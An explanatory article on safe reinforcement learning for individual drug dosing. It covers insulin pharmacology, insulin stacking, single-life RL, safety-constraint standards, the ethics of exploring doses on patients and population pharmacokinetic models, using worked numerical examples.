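# Safe reinforcement learning for dosing an individual patient

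## Drug dosing as a control problem

Drug dosing is the choice of how much of a drug to give a patient, and when. For many drugs a doctor makes this choice once, but for others, such as insulin and anaesthetics, someone has to make it repeatedly for the same patient, and each new measurement affects the next dose. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one candidate method for making these repeated choices. It is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn a rule for choosing future ones. Safe RL adds the requirement that the patient not be harmed while the program is still learning.

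Repeated dosing is a loop in which a nurse, a patient or a device takes a measurement, gives a dose, waits for the drug to act and measures again. Engineers call this a control problem, and whatever chooses the dose is the controller. The controller is meant to keep the drug level within the therapeutic window, the range between too little drug to help and so much that the harm outweighs the benefit. When the window is narrow, ordinary differences between people are enough to make a standard dose too low for some patients and too high for others.

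Pharmacologists split the path from dose to effect into two parts. Pharmacokinetics (PK) covers how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates the drug, and pharmacodynamics (PD) covers the drug's effects on the body. The central PK quantity is clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per unit of time. The effect often lags behind the concentration in the blood, which can peak well before the effect does. This lag causes much of the difficulty in dosing, because the controller has to choose the next dose before it can observe the full effect of the last one.

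### The limits for blood glucose

Insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, has both a narrow window and a long delay. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that gives a reading every one to five minutes.

Clinicians aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and they call the share of time a patient spends there the time in range. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets a goal of more than 70% time in range for most adults. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Glucose below 54 mg/dL is serious and needs immediate treatment, because symptoms caused by too little glucose in the brain begin around that level.

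Glucose targets allow more time above range than below it because low glucose can cause severe harm much faster. Most adults may spend up to a quarter of the day, six hours, above 180 mg/dL, but should spend less than 4% of it, about 58 minutes, below 70, and less than 1%, about 14 minutes, below 54. High glucose can do serious damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but this develops over years. The American Diabetes Association cites a large trial in type 1 diabetes in which tighter control cut the onset and progression of such damage by 50 to 76%. Severe low glucose can lead to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death within a single episode. Very high glucose can also cause emergencies, but a controller can usually still add insulin when glucose is at 220 mg/dL. If it has given too much insulin, it cannot remove it, and the patient has to eat sugar or take glucagon, a hormone that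 raises glucose.

Under the guidelines, people are expected to go above 180 at times, so it is not a safety bound in the strict sense of a limit that glucose must never cross. The lower limits come closer to being one. For patients in hospital, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends no time below 70.

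### A patient in three equations

To choose a dose well, a controller needs some account of how glucose will respond. One of the smallest useful accounts has three equations, in which a prime means the rate of change per minute:

G' = −p1(G − Gb) − GX + D

X' = −p2 X + p3(I − Ib)

I' = −n(I − Ib) + a

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam et al., 2024) uses this form to simulate a patient who has just eaten.

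In the first equation, G is the glucose in the blood and Gb is its baseline. The term with p1 returns glucose towards that baseline without extra insulin. The term GX removes glucose in proportion to both G and X, the strength of insulin's action in the tissues. D is the glucose arriving from the meal. Tian and colleagues start it at 4 mg/dL per minute and have it fall by about 1% a minute, which would add 400 mg/dL in total if no glucose were removed.

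The third equation is the pharmacokinetic one. I is the insulin in the blood plasma, Ib is its baseline, and a is the insulin that the controller gives. The body removes insulin above the baseline at the rate n, which equals clearance divided by the volume through which the insulin spreads.

X links plasma insulin to glucose. Plasma insulin above baseline raises X at a rate set by p3, and X decays at the rate p2. The ratio p3/p2 is a standard index of insulin sensitivity, meaning how much glucose-lowering action a patient gets from a given level of insulin.

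The model delays insulin's effect on glucose because simpler versions, in which plasma insulin acts directly, did not fit the data. Richard Bergman and Claudio Cobelli, who built the original model in 1978, tried simpler versions first. Bergman (2021) recounts in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation* that his laboratory had injected glucose into a vein and sampled the blood every minute for three hours, and that no model without a delay could account for the results. Later experiments measured insulin in the lymph of skeletal muscle, a stand-in for the fluid around the muscle cells, and found that the muscle's glucose uptake followed the insulin in that fluid. The delay was explained by insulin's slow passage from blood to tissue. The original model had only the first two equations and took measured plasma insulin as an input. Dosing needs the third because a controller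 sets a and affects I only indirectly.

Of the three quantities, the glucose sensor measures only G. It does not measure the insulin in the plasma or its action in the tissues, through which a recent dose will continue to lower glucose.

Tian and colleagues set n at 0.2 per minute and p2 at 0.005 per minute for their simulated patient, which puts the two timescales far apart. Solving the equations for a single quick dose shows that half of the added insulin leaves the plasma in about three and a half minutes. X peaks after about 19 minutes, when 98% of the added insulin has left the plasma, and then takes well over two hours to halve.

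The model still makes the controller's task easier than it is in practice, because it puts insulin straight into the plasma, while most patients take it under the skin. *Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Contemporary Pharmacotherapy for Metabolic Syndrome*, a review of current drugs, reports that regular human insulin peaks in the plasma two to four hours after injection and acts for roughly five to eight hours in total. Newer rapid-acting insulins are faster but still take time to work.

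### Why a second dose can come too soon

Suppose the simulated patient has a glucose of 250 mg/dL and no meal on the way, and the controller gives exactly the dose that will eventually bring it down to 110. An hour later the sensor reads about 205. The dose is working as intended, but roughly three quarters of its effect is still to come. A controller that responds only to the current reading, which is still far too high, gives a second dose large enough to bring glucose from 205 down to 110.

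As both doses take full effect, glucose falls below 70 between seven and eight hours after the first dose and ends near 59. Each dose was correct for a patient with no earlier insulin still acting, but this patient did have earlier insulin still acting.

Tian and colleagues simplify the body by setting p1 to zero, so nothing in their equations raises glucose after it falls. In a real person, food and glucose released by the liver can raise it. But the American Diabetes Association notes that many people with diabetes have a weakened natural defence against low glucose, so it would be unwise to rely on the body to correct the dosing mistake.

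Clinicians call this insulin stacking. According to Olsen and colleagues, worry about it has historically held back the use of continuous glucose monitors in hospitals. A new reading every few minutes gives clinicians more information, but it can also tempt them to give another correction dose each time.

The usual remedy is for the insulin pump to estimate "insulin on board", the part of earlier doses that is still active, and subtract it from the next correction. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that calculates this as a straight-line decline, so with the duration of action set to four hours, a dose of 10 units counts as 5 units after two hours. This would have worked very well in the example above. After one hour the pump would count 75% of the first dose as active, and the correction from 205 to 110 needs about 76% of that dose, so the pump would recommend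 almost no additional insulin.

The pump's estimate of remaining insulin is less accurate later on. After four hours the pump counts no remaining insulin, although in the simulated patient about 31% of the effect is still to come. The estimate depends on an assumed duration of insulin action, and the correct duration differs between people. Automated pumps can also have this problem. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a guide to pumps that adjust insulin by themselves, warns about patients who forget a mealtime dose and take it late. By then the pump has already given extra insulin in response to rising glucose, and some dose calculators don't count it.

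### The same loop in the terms of reinforcement learning

In RL, the controller is an agent, and its interaction with the patient is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The state is everything about the patient that matters for what happens next, which in the three-equation model means G, X, I and the time since the meal. The action is the dose a. The policy is the rule for choosing a dose based on what the agent knows of the state.

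The agent observes only part of the full state. Tian and colleagues give it three numbers: the current glucose, its change since the last reading, and the minutes since the meal. This choice is sensible because the first equation relates glucose, its rate of change and the incoming meal to insulin action, X, so the three numbers together provide a good deal of information about X. They provide less about insulin in the plasma that has yet to reach the tissues, and they help only to the extent that the meal is absorbed as expected.

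The reward is a number that scores each step. Tian and colleagues use a formula known as the Magni risk function:

r = −(3.35506 × ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The penalty is lowest, at zero, when glucose is about 139 mg/dL. It is 0.31 at 180, 2.2 at 70 and 4.3 at 54. A high glucose level doesn't receive the same penalty as 54 until it reaches about 368. The penalty rises more steeply on the low side to reflect the clinical judgement that low glucose is the more urgent danger. But an agent that maximises its total reward can still accept a short spell of low glucose in exchange for enough good hours elsewhere, which is the argument for also imposing a safety bound that applies regardless of reward.

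A single reward is a poor guide when the effect of a dose arrives hours later, so RL works with the value function, the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy π:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters clinically when dosing insulin. Tian and colleagues' glucose simulation uses ten-minute steps, so an episode of low glucose three hours away is 18 steps ahead. That episode keeps about 83% of its weight in the current decision if γ is 0.99, but only 15% if γ is 0.9. At the lower value, an agent could learn to stack doses because the resulting low glucose counts for so little.

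The agent finds a good policy through exploration, which means choosing actions whose effects are uncertain in order to learn from them. The learning component of Tian and colleagues' system samples each dose at random around the dose it currently estimates to be best. Sometimes the sampled dose is too high, which is harmless in a simulator but may injure a patient, who can't be reset as a simulation can.

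The same vocabulary applies outside diabetes. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, uses it for propofol, a general anaesthetic. The measurement is the bispectral index, a score of the depth of anaesthesia, and the reward grows as the index nears its target. The action, chosen every five seconds, is to dose or not to dose. Two minutes contain 24 choices and so more than 16 million possible sequences, too many to try one by one even on a computer. Ribba therefore argues for a method that learns a rule instead. The study was theoretical and simulated its patients with the true PK/PD model, so it could not test what happens when the model is wrong.

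### What fixed doses and tables leave open

A dosing table is also a policy, because it maps a glucose reading to a number of units of insulin. Its great advantage is that a doctor can check every entry. *A Survey of Insulin-Dependent Diabetes* describes the traditional arrangement, in which patients measure their glucose several times a day and look up the dose, allowing for meals, sleep and exercise themselves, and the doctor revises the routine only at scheduled visits.

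Modern dose calculators go a step further and include personal constants. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for diabetes software, uses a typical formula:

dose = carbohydrate / ICR + (glucose − target) / ISF − insulin on board

The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. Suppose a patient with an ICR of 10 and an ISF of 45 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, with glucose at 200, a target of 110 and one unit of insulin still active. The formula gives 6 units for the meal plus 2 to lower glucose to the target, minus the 1 still active, for a dose of 7 units. The software then applies an upper limit to the dose. Only clinicians can change the ICR and ISF.

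Those constants describe a patient whose physiology does not change. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* observes that the need for background insulin varies from day to day and even minute to minute, with exercise, illness and food. The swings can be sharper in hospital. In the three equations, p2, p3 and n differ between patients and also drift within one patient. The sensor supplies evidence of this drift every few minutes, but with a fixed table, most of it goes unused until the next appointment.

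## Why a patient is a single-life setting

Most RL programs learn over many attempts. A program learning a video game can lose thousands of times, because losing does no harm and the game resets afterward. A patient gets one course of treatment, and every dose acts on a body that earlier doses have changed.

### One trial, with no way back

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of problem as single-life reinforcement learning. The definition uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an RL problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount γ and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent has stored experience from a source process and must act in a target process. The target has the same states, actions and rewards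 but differs in some way, such as its transition function or starting states. The agent tries to maximize its discounted reward in a single trial in the target process, without resets or human help.

Chen and colleagues had robots in mind, such as one that knows a building from before a disaster and must fetch something from the ruins, but drug dosing also fits most of the definition. Other patients' records are the source, and the new patient is the target. The difference between the earlier patients' transition functions and the new patient's is a cause of model mismatch, the gap between the patient the model predicts and the actual patient.

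Chen and colleagues make an assumption about mistakes that doesn't fit a patient. They assume that the target has no sink states (states the agent can never leave) other than the successful end of the task, so the agent can recover from any mistake by itself. This is reasonable for their simulated tasks, which include organising a tabletop and working a robot arm in a kitchen, and their method relies on it. They reward the agent for moving towards states that resemble the best ones in its earlier experience, so that it finds its way back after going astray, and they report 20 to 60% more success than with the alternatives they tried. They also allow the agent tens of thousands of steps. At the ten-minute interval of Tian and colleagues' glucose simulation, 10,000 steps would take a patient about 69 days.

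Dosing breaks the assumption because death is a sink state, and a single episode of severe low glucose can cause it. The controller can also lose the ability to prevent harm long before anything looks wrong. In the earlier example of insulin stacking, glucose did not fall below 70 mg/dL until six to seven hours after the second dose, which the controller could not take back. The patient could still eat sugar, but Chen and colleagues rule out such outside help.

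RL researchers had noticed the general problem earlier. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the usual guarantees for exploration rely on ergodicity, the property that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems lack it because they would break before the agent had explored much. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves how poor a learner's prospects are without ergodicity, and argues that the difficulty is fundamental and will not go away as AI improves.

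Tian and colleagues take the term "single-life" from Chen and colleagues but use it more strictly, for applications in which the controller must avoid unsafe states from the first trial. Their main example is drug dosing, where they tolerate no harm to the patient during exploration. An agent that enters an unsafe state and then recovers can succeed under Chen and colleagues' definition but fails under the stricter one. To meet it, Tian and colleagues pair a cautious controller, built on a model of other patients, with an agent that learns from the new patient.

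### Three standards of safety

"No harm" needs a more exact definition before anyone can check whether a controller achieves it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations of safety constraints, which mostly amount to three standards.

The most popular is a limit on expected cumulative cost. The designer gives each step a cost c, for instance 1 for a day on which glucose falls below 54 mg/dL and 0 for any other day, and requires that

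E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ξ

where ξ is the budget. A Markov decision process with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Its popularity is partly a matter of convenience, because the cost has the same form as the value function and an algorithm can combine the two with a weight. The American Diabetes Association's goal of less than 4% of the time below 70 is also a budget of this general kind, although it applies to one person's own readings.

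The expectation E averages over many imagined runs, which can hide a risk that matters greatly in a single run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip against 80, so it looks better to an agent that compares single trips. But a robot that always takes it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. If the comparison includes the deliveries a destroyed robot never makes, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on.

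A stricter standard limits the probability of any violation over the whole period:

P(at least one unsafe state between start and finish) ≤ δ

A patient's safety depends on the chance of at least one violation over the whole treatment. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic level of safety step by step, and a limit that sounds strict for one step can be loose over a long treatment. If a patient has a 1% chance of a violation each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. To keep the yearly chance down to 1%, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 36,000.

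The strictest standard requires the controller to satisfy the safety bound at every step with probability 1. Brunke and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and Tian and colleagues' wording implies this standard.

In reality the days are not independent, because a patient who differs from the model today will probably differ from it tomorrow. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of patients have a violation every day and the other 99% never do. The average daily chance is still 1%, and the expected number of bad days per patient is still 3.65 a year. This policy would meet a budget of four bad days a year, averaged over patients, just as a policy that gives nearly everyone a few bad days would. This policy would also meet a 1% limit on the yearly probability of a violation, if the probability is for a patient drawn at random. In a single-life setting, the probability has to be low for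 each kind of patient who might turn up, not just on average.

A tight enough cost budget does imply a limit on the probability of any unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a construction for a period of T + 1 steps in which each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. Guaranteeing a 1% limit over a year this way would require a budget of 0.01 expected bad days instead of 3.65. The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. The constraint also rejects some policies that satisfy the probability limit, including the one above that concentrates its failures in 1% of patients, though a doctor would want to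 reject that one anyway.

The standards also differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes methods that limit expected cost and learn by interacting with the environment. Several of these guarantee safety after learning has converged, but only one, DOPE, also guarantees it during training. Most of the survey's methods for hard constraints do cover training. A patient's treatment includes the training period, so a guarantee that begins when learning ends comes too late.

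### Why observed failures come too late

Some methods need no model of the patient. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes this as the main advantage of soft constraints, which penalise violations without ruling them out. The agent instead learns what is dangerous from experience, which is a problem when dosing a patient because gaining that experience means exposing the patient to the danger.

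In the simplest case in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), the learner tries the available actions and permanently drops any that causes damage. If an unsafe action causes damage with probability μ at each use, the learner uses it 1/μ times on average before dropping it. A dose that injures the patient one time in 20 would therefore be given 20 times on average, with the injury occurring on the last. The learner never drops a safe action, and it finds all the unsafe ones in a finite expected time. This is a good result for equipment that someone can repair. But the learner identifies each unsafe action only after it has caused damage once, and Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model.

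A cleverer algorithm would not remove the difficulty, because until the first failure, a safe dose and a dangerous one have identical records. Even a long clean record does not prove that a dose is safe. A dose with a 3% risk of injury per use would get through 100 uses without incident about 5% of the time. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) found the same limit in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, where an agent learns a measure of safety by sampling. Using the unfinished measure during learning greatly reduced failures, but they could guarantee safety only once the agent had learned it.

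Glucose readings give a controller more information than a record of injuries does. If a dose lowers a patient's glucose from 150 to 85 mg/dL, the controller can infer that a much larger dose would be dangerous without giving it. I think this is the strongest reason for optimism about learning in this setting, but that inference depends on knowing beforehand that a larger dose lowers glucose further, and roughly by how much.

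Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) state this kind of assumption formally in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. An action that is right in one situation is assumed to be nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two. Without such an assumption, any untried action could be a disaster, so they call learning by direct trial "hopeless".

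Plaut and colleagues also let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and one of their examples is a human doctor supervising an AI doctor. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent can come to match the mentor's safety while asking less and less often. This guarantee is limited for dosing because it is relative to the mentor, and a doctor who knows a great deal about patients in general does not yet know how a new patient will respond.

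### A dose that is safe for every plausible patient

Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that go into the problem. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*. Let U be the set of all systems compatible with what the learner knows so far, and let S(f) be the set of choices that would be safe if the true system were f. A choice is certain to be safe if and only if it belongs to S(f) for every f in U. If the learner knows nothing, U contains every conceivable system and no choice is certain to be safe. As observations rule systems out, U shrinks, and the set of choices certain to be safe can only stay the same or grow.

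Ahmadi and colleagues mostly apply the rule to the choice of a starting state, but it works equally well for a dose. Take a drug that a pump infuses at a constant rate. Once the level has settled, the body removes the drug as fast as the pump supplies it, so

steady concentration = infusion rate / clearance

Suppose the therapeutic window is 10 to 20 mg/L. The safe rates then run from 10 to 20 times the clearance:

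| Clearance (L/h) | Safe infusion rates (mg/h) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 to 40 |
| 3 | 30 to 60 |
| 5 | 50 to 100 |
| 6 | 60 to 120 |

If the doctor knows only that the patient's clearance is between 3 and 5 L/h, rates from 50 to 60 mg/h are safe across that whole range. If the clearance could be anywhere from 2 to 6 L/h, no single rate is safe for every possibility, because a patient with a clearance of 2 L/h can safely receive at most 40 mg/h and a patient with a clearance of 6 L/h needs at least 60 mg/h. Since the top of the therapeutic window is twice the bottom, a common safe rate exists only when the highest plausible clearance is no more than twice the lowest.

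With the narrower range, the controller can learn safely. Suppose it infuses 55 mg/h, which is within the safe range of 50–60 mg/h, and the settled level measures 13.75 mg/L, with a possible error of 10%. The clearance must then be between about 3.6 and 4.4 L/h, which widens the range of safe rates to about 44–73 mg/h.

With the wider range, a controller may still be able to dose both patients safely, because the level takes time to settle. Suppose the drug spreads through a known volume of 30 litres and the infusion runs at 60 mg/h. After six hours, the level is about 9.9 mg/L in the patient with a clearance of 2 and 7.0 mg/L in the patient with a clearance of 6. A good assay can tell these apart, and the slow-clearing patient will not exceed 20 mg/L until about 16 and a half hours. So although no fixed rate is safe for both patients, a plan to measure at six hours and then adjust the rate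 could be. This requires a prompt, accurate measurement and a drug whose harm follows its current level. Insulin given under the skin does not meet the second requirement, because much of its effect is still to come when the reading arrives.

The argument also needs firm limits on clearance, which can rarely be established from other patients' data. A sample can show that a clearance below 3 L/h is rare, but not that it is impossible. "Safe for every patient compatible with what is known" therefore means safe for every patient within limits someone has chosen, and a patient outside them is not covered by the guarantee.

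### Why giving nothing is not a safe default

A robot can often stop moving when the safe action is unclear, but a dosing controller has no equivalent option. A rate of zero is outside every range in the table. People with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin. In intensive care, both too little and too much pain treatment can compromise a patient's safety (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*).

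But one of the two errors can be more urgent to avoid than the other. In the infusion example with clearances of 2 to 6 L/h, a rate of 40 mg/h keeps every patient at or below 20 mg/L but leaves the fastest-clearing patient at 6.7 mg/L, well under the window. This is a sensible starting rate for a drug whose toxicity is dangerous and whose benefit can wait a day, but for an antibiotic in a patient with a severe infection, it could be more dangerous than a higher rate.

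### The ethics of exploring on a patient

Doctors already accept some risk when they start a drug, see how the patient responds and adjust the dose. If that is ethical, demanding zero risk from a machine looks like a double standard and could deprive patients of better control.

Dose-finding research allows considerably more harm than this. A phase I trial, the first stage of testing a drug in people, often looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulates two standard designs for such trials. The designs averaged a little over eight dose-limiting toxicities per trial and gave about a quarter of the patients a dose above the true maximum, yet picked the correct dose only 59% of the time.

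As the objection says, medicine does not require zero risk, but that alone does not make all exploration acceptable. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US rules on research with human subjects, distinguishes practice from research by purpose. Practice aims solely at the well-being of the individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, while research aims at general knowledge. Under the report, any activity with an element of research should be reviewed to protect participants.

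A doctor who raises a dose because the current one isn't working is engaged in practice, not research, and learns something as a by-product. An RL agent that samples doses at random around its best estimate is harder to classify, because it gives some doses for information even though it rates them below the best available. The same patient may benefit later, which makes this closer to practice than a phase I trial, where most of the benefit goes to future patients. If the developer also pools the results to improve the system for other people, the dosing is partly research and the case for review is much clearer.

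A system that keeps learning also complicates approval and consent. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish change in a system over time from differences between versions in use at the same time. A controller that learns from each patient would have both. Two patients with the same device could receive different policies, and the regulator might not have seen evidence for either. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance from 2017 to 2025, links adaptive trials to a greater need for ethical oversight when an unvalidated update could put patients at risk.

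### What "no harm" can reasonably mean

One way to make the demand realistic is to compare a dose with what the patient would otherwise have received. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as a worse outcome than a baseline action would have produced for the same person, and the harm rate as the share of people for whom this happens. In its example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but a harm rate of one half. Surgery only the first time gives 29, with a harm rate of one quarter.

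The definition captures what a patient would care about, but nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation between the two, which cannot be estimated from the data. Suppose a new policy raises time in range by 5 percentage points on average, and outcomes under the old and new policies each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the outcomes are normally distributed, their formula implies that the new policy leaves about 36% of patients worse off when the correlation is zero, but about 13% when it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend varying the correlation to see how much the conclusions change.

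It also makes sense to treat recoverable and irreversible harm differently. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and notes that they require accurate models and make the controller more cautious. Soft constraints suit violations the system can recover from. A few minutes at 68 mg/dL is recoverable for most patients, and no controller could rule it out for someone who takes insulin and then misses a meal. A cumulative budget no larger than the one clinicians already accept is a reasonable limit on such episodes.

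For seizures, coma and death, the limit should be on the probability of the event over the whole treatment, including the learning period. It should hold for each kind of patient within a stated range, and the risk should be no higher than under the care the patient would otherwise receive. This is weaker than Tian and colleagues' "no harm", but a developer could test it, and a patient could understand it well enough to consent. It still depends on the stated range including the patient.

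## How records of other patients become an estimated patient model

Before a new patient's first measurement, all the evidence about how they will respond comes from other patients' treatment. A typical record contains the doses and their times, the measurements that followed, and characteristics such as weight, age and kidney function. A modeller chooses equations that describe how the drug moves through the body, then searches for the parameter values that make the recorded measurements most probable. The equations with these values are the estimated patient model.

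People clear the cancer drug methotrexate, for example, at widely varying rates, and those who clear a high dose slowly risk damage to the liver, kidneys and gut. For *Development and validation of high-dose methotrexate population pharmacokinetic models* (2026), Blackman, Yelvington and colleagues used the hospital records of 208 adults. Staff had usually measured the drug level every 24 hours after an infusion started. The modellers discarded 53 of 2,448 measurements, in some cases because they suspected that drug left in the infusion line had contaminated the sample. They built the model on 145 patients and kept the other 63 for testing.

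The next step was to choose the model's structure. Most models of this kind use compartments, which Otalvaro, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *A proof of concept reinforcement learning based tool*, describe as interconnected tanks. Drug flows between tanks and mixes instantly within each one. Blackman and colleagues tried one, two and three tanks and chose three. The tanks don't correspond to particular organs, because modellers choose them mainly to reproduce the shape of the concentration curve.

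### One patient's clearance

Fitting each patient separately would fail for many of them, since half had nine measurements or fewer, spread over several doses. Treating all the measurements as if they came from one person would hide the differences that matter for dosing. Nonlinear mixed-effects modelling avoids both problems by estimating the typical patient and the spread around that patient together. For clearance, a common form is

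CL_i = CL_typical × (weight_i / 70)^0.75 × exp(η_i), with η_i drawn from N(0, ω²)

CL_typical is the clearance of a typical 70 kg patient. Weight is a covariate, a recorded characteristic that explains part of the difference between patients. Because the exponent is 0.75, clearance rises less than proportionally with weight, so a 140 kg patient has about 1.7 times the clearance of a 70 kg patient. The random effect η_i stands for everything else that makes patient i different, and ω sets how large those differences tend to be. An ω of 0.3 means clearance varies by roughly 30% among patients of the same weight.

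A second equation links clearance to the measurements. With the proportional error that Blackman and colleagues used, measurement j of patient i is

y_ij = f(dose, time, CL_i, …) × (1 + ε_ij)

where f is the level that the compartments predict. The residual error ε_ij covers assay error, wrongly recorded times and faults in the model itself. Repeated measurements allow the software to separate the two kinds of variation. If all of a patient's levels lie above the typical curve, that points to a low clearance, while scatter around the patient's own curve points to residual error.

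Suppose the infused drug from the previous section, with its therapeutic window of 10 to 20 mg/L, has a CL_typical of 4 L/h and an ω of 0.3. For a new patient of 50 kg, the weight term is (50/70)^0.75, or 0.777, so the best first guess for clearance is 3.11 L/h. A rate of 46.6 mg/h should then give a level of 15 mg/L, the middle of the window. But if this patient's η is −0.3, one standard deviation below typical, the true clearance is 2.30 L/h and the level settles at 20.2 mg/L, just above the window. Under these assumptions, about 17% of 50 kg patients on that rate would end up above the window and 9% below it.

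More covariates can narrow the spread. Modellers usually add them one at a time and keep those that improve the fit enough. In *The Hydroxyurea Absorption Phenotype*, a study of a sickle cell drug, a covariate enters the model if it lowers −2 times the log-likelihood by more than 3.84, and stays only if removing it would raise that figure by more than 7.88. For methotrexate, Blackman and colleagues arrived at

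CL = 9.41 × (BSA/1.97)^0.61 × (creatinine/68.08)^−0.56 × exp(0.01 if female)

in litres per hour, where BSA is body surface area in square metres. Creatinine, in µmol/L, is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A man of average size with a creatinine of 120 has a predicted clearance of 6.9 L/h, 27% below that of a man with an average creatinine. The term for sex changes clearance by only 1%, with a confidence interval that runs from an 8% decrease to an 11% increase, although including it improved the overall fit.

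The form of the equation depends on the patients. A model for newborns in *Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring, Clinical Outcomes and Population Pharmacokinetic Model Evaluation* adds a term for age counted from the mother's last period, because clearance increases as a baby matures. For a 3 kg baby at 40 weeks with a creatinine of 34 µmol/L, the model predicts a vancomycin clearance of 0.28 L/h. If the creatinine doubles, the predicted clearance falls to 0.18 L/h.

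Covariates leave most of the variation unexplained. In the methotrexate model, they cut the between-patient variation in clearance from 29% to 24%, removing only about a third of the variance. *Factors influencing pharmacokinetics of 5-fluorouracil in cancer patients* reviewed 21 models of another cancer drug and found that most still had 20 to 35% variation after covariates were included.

These percentages can be compared with the rule from the previous section that one fixed rate suits everyone only if the highest plausible clearance is no more than twice the lowest. To fit the middle 95% of patients into a twofold range, ω has to be below about 0.18. Fluorouracil's target exposure is much narrower, at 20 to 24 mg·h/L, and would require an ω below 0.05. So for drugs like these, a dose based on covariates alone will miss the target in many patients, however well the modeller estimates the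 equation.

### The typical patient, the distribution and the virtual cohort

A population analysis can supply a controller with three things. The simplest is a model of the typical patient, with every η set to zero. It is quick to compute and gives a reasonable first dose, but it gives no information about risk. In the worked example, it predicts only a single value, 15 mg/L.

The 17% and 9% above come from the full distribution over patients. Modellers assume its shape, usually a bell curve for η. That assumption can be badly wrong if the population contains distinct groups, as it does for drugs that the liver enzyme CYP2D6 breaks down. *From Population-Based PBPK to Individualized Virtual Twins* (Gonçalves, Barata and Vale, 2026) describes how genetic variants make some people poor metabolisers and others ultrarapid ones. A single bell curve fitted to two such groups could place the "typical"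 patient in the gap between them. Otalvaro and colleagues prefer a method that assumes no particular shape. It represents the population as a set of weighted points, each a complete set of parameter values, with no more points than patients.

An RL agent usually needs a virtual cohort, a set of simulated patients whose covariates and random effects a program draws from the distribution. Maier (2021), in *Bayesian data assimilation and reinforcement learning for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, trained a policy this way for paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that lowers counts of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. In 1,000 new virtual patients, the policy led to fewer life-threatening drops in neutrophils than standard dosing. Fewer patients also had no drop at all, a sign that the dose may have been too weak. As in Ribba's propofol study, the test patients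 came from the same model used to train the policy, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would dose real patients.

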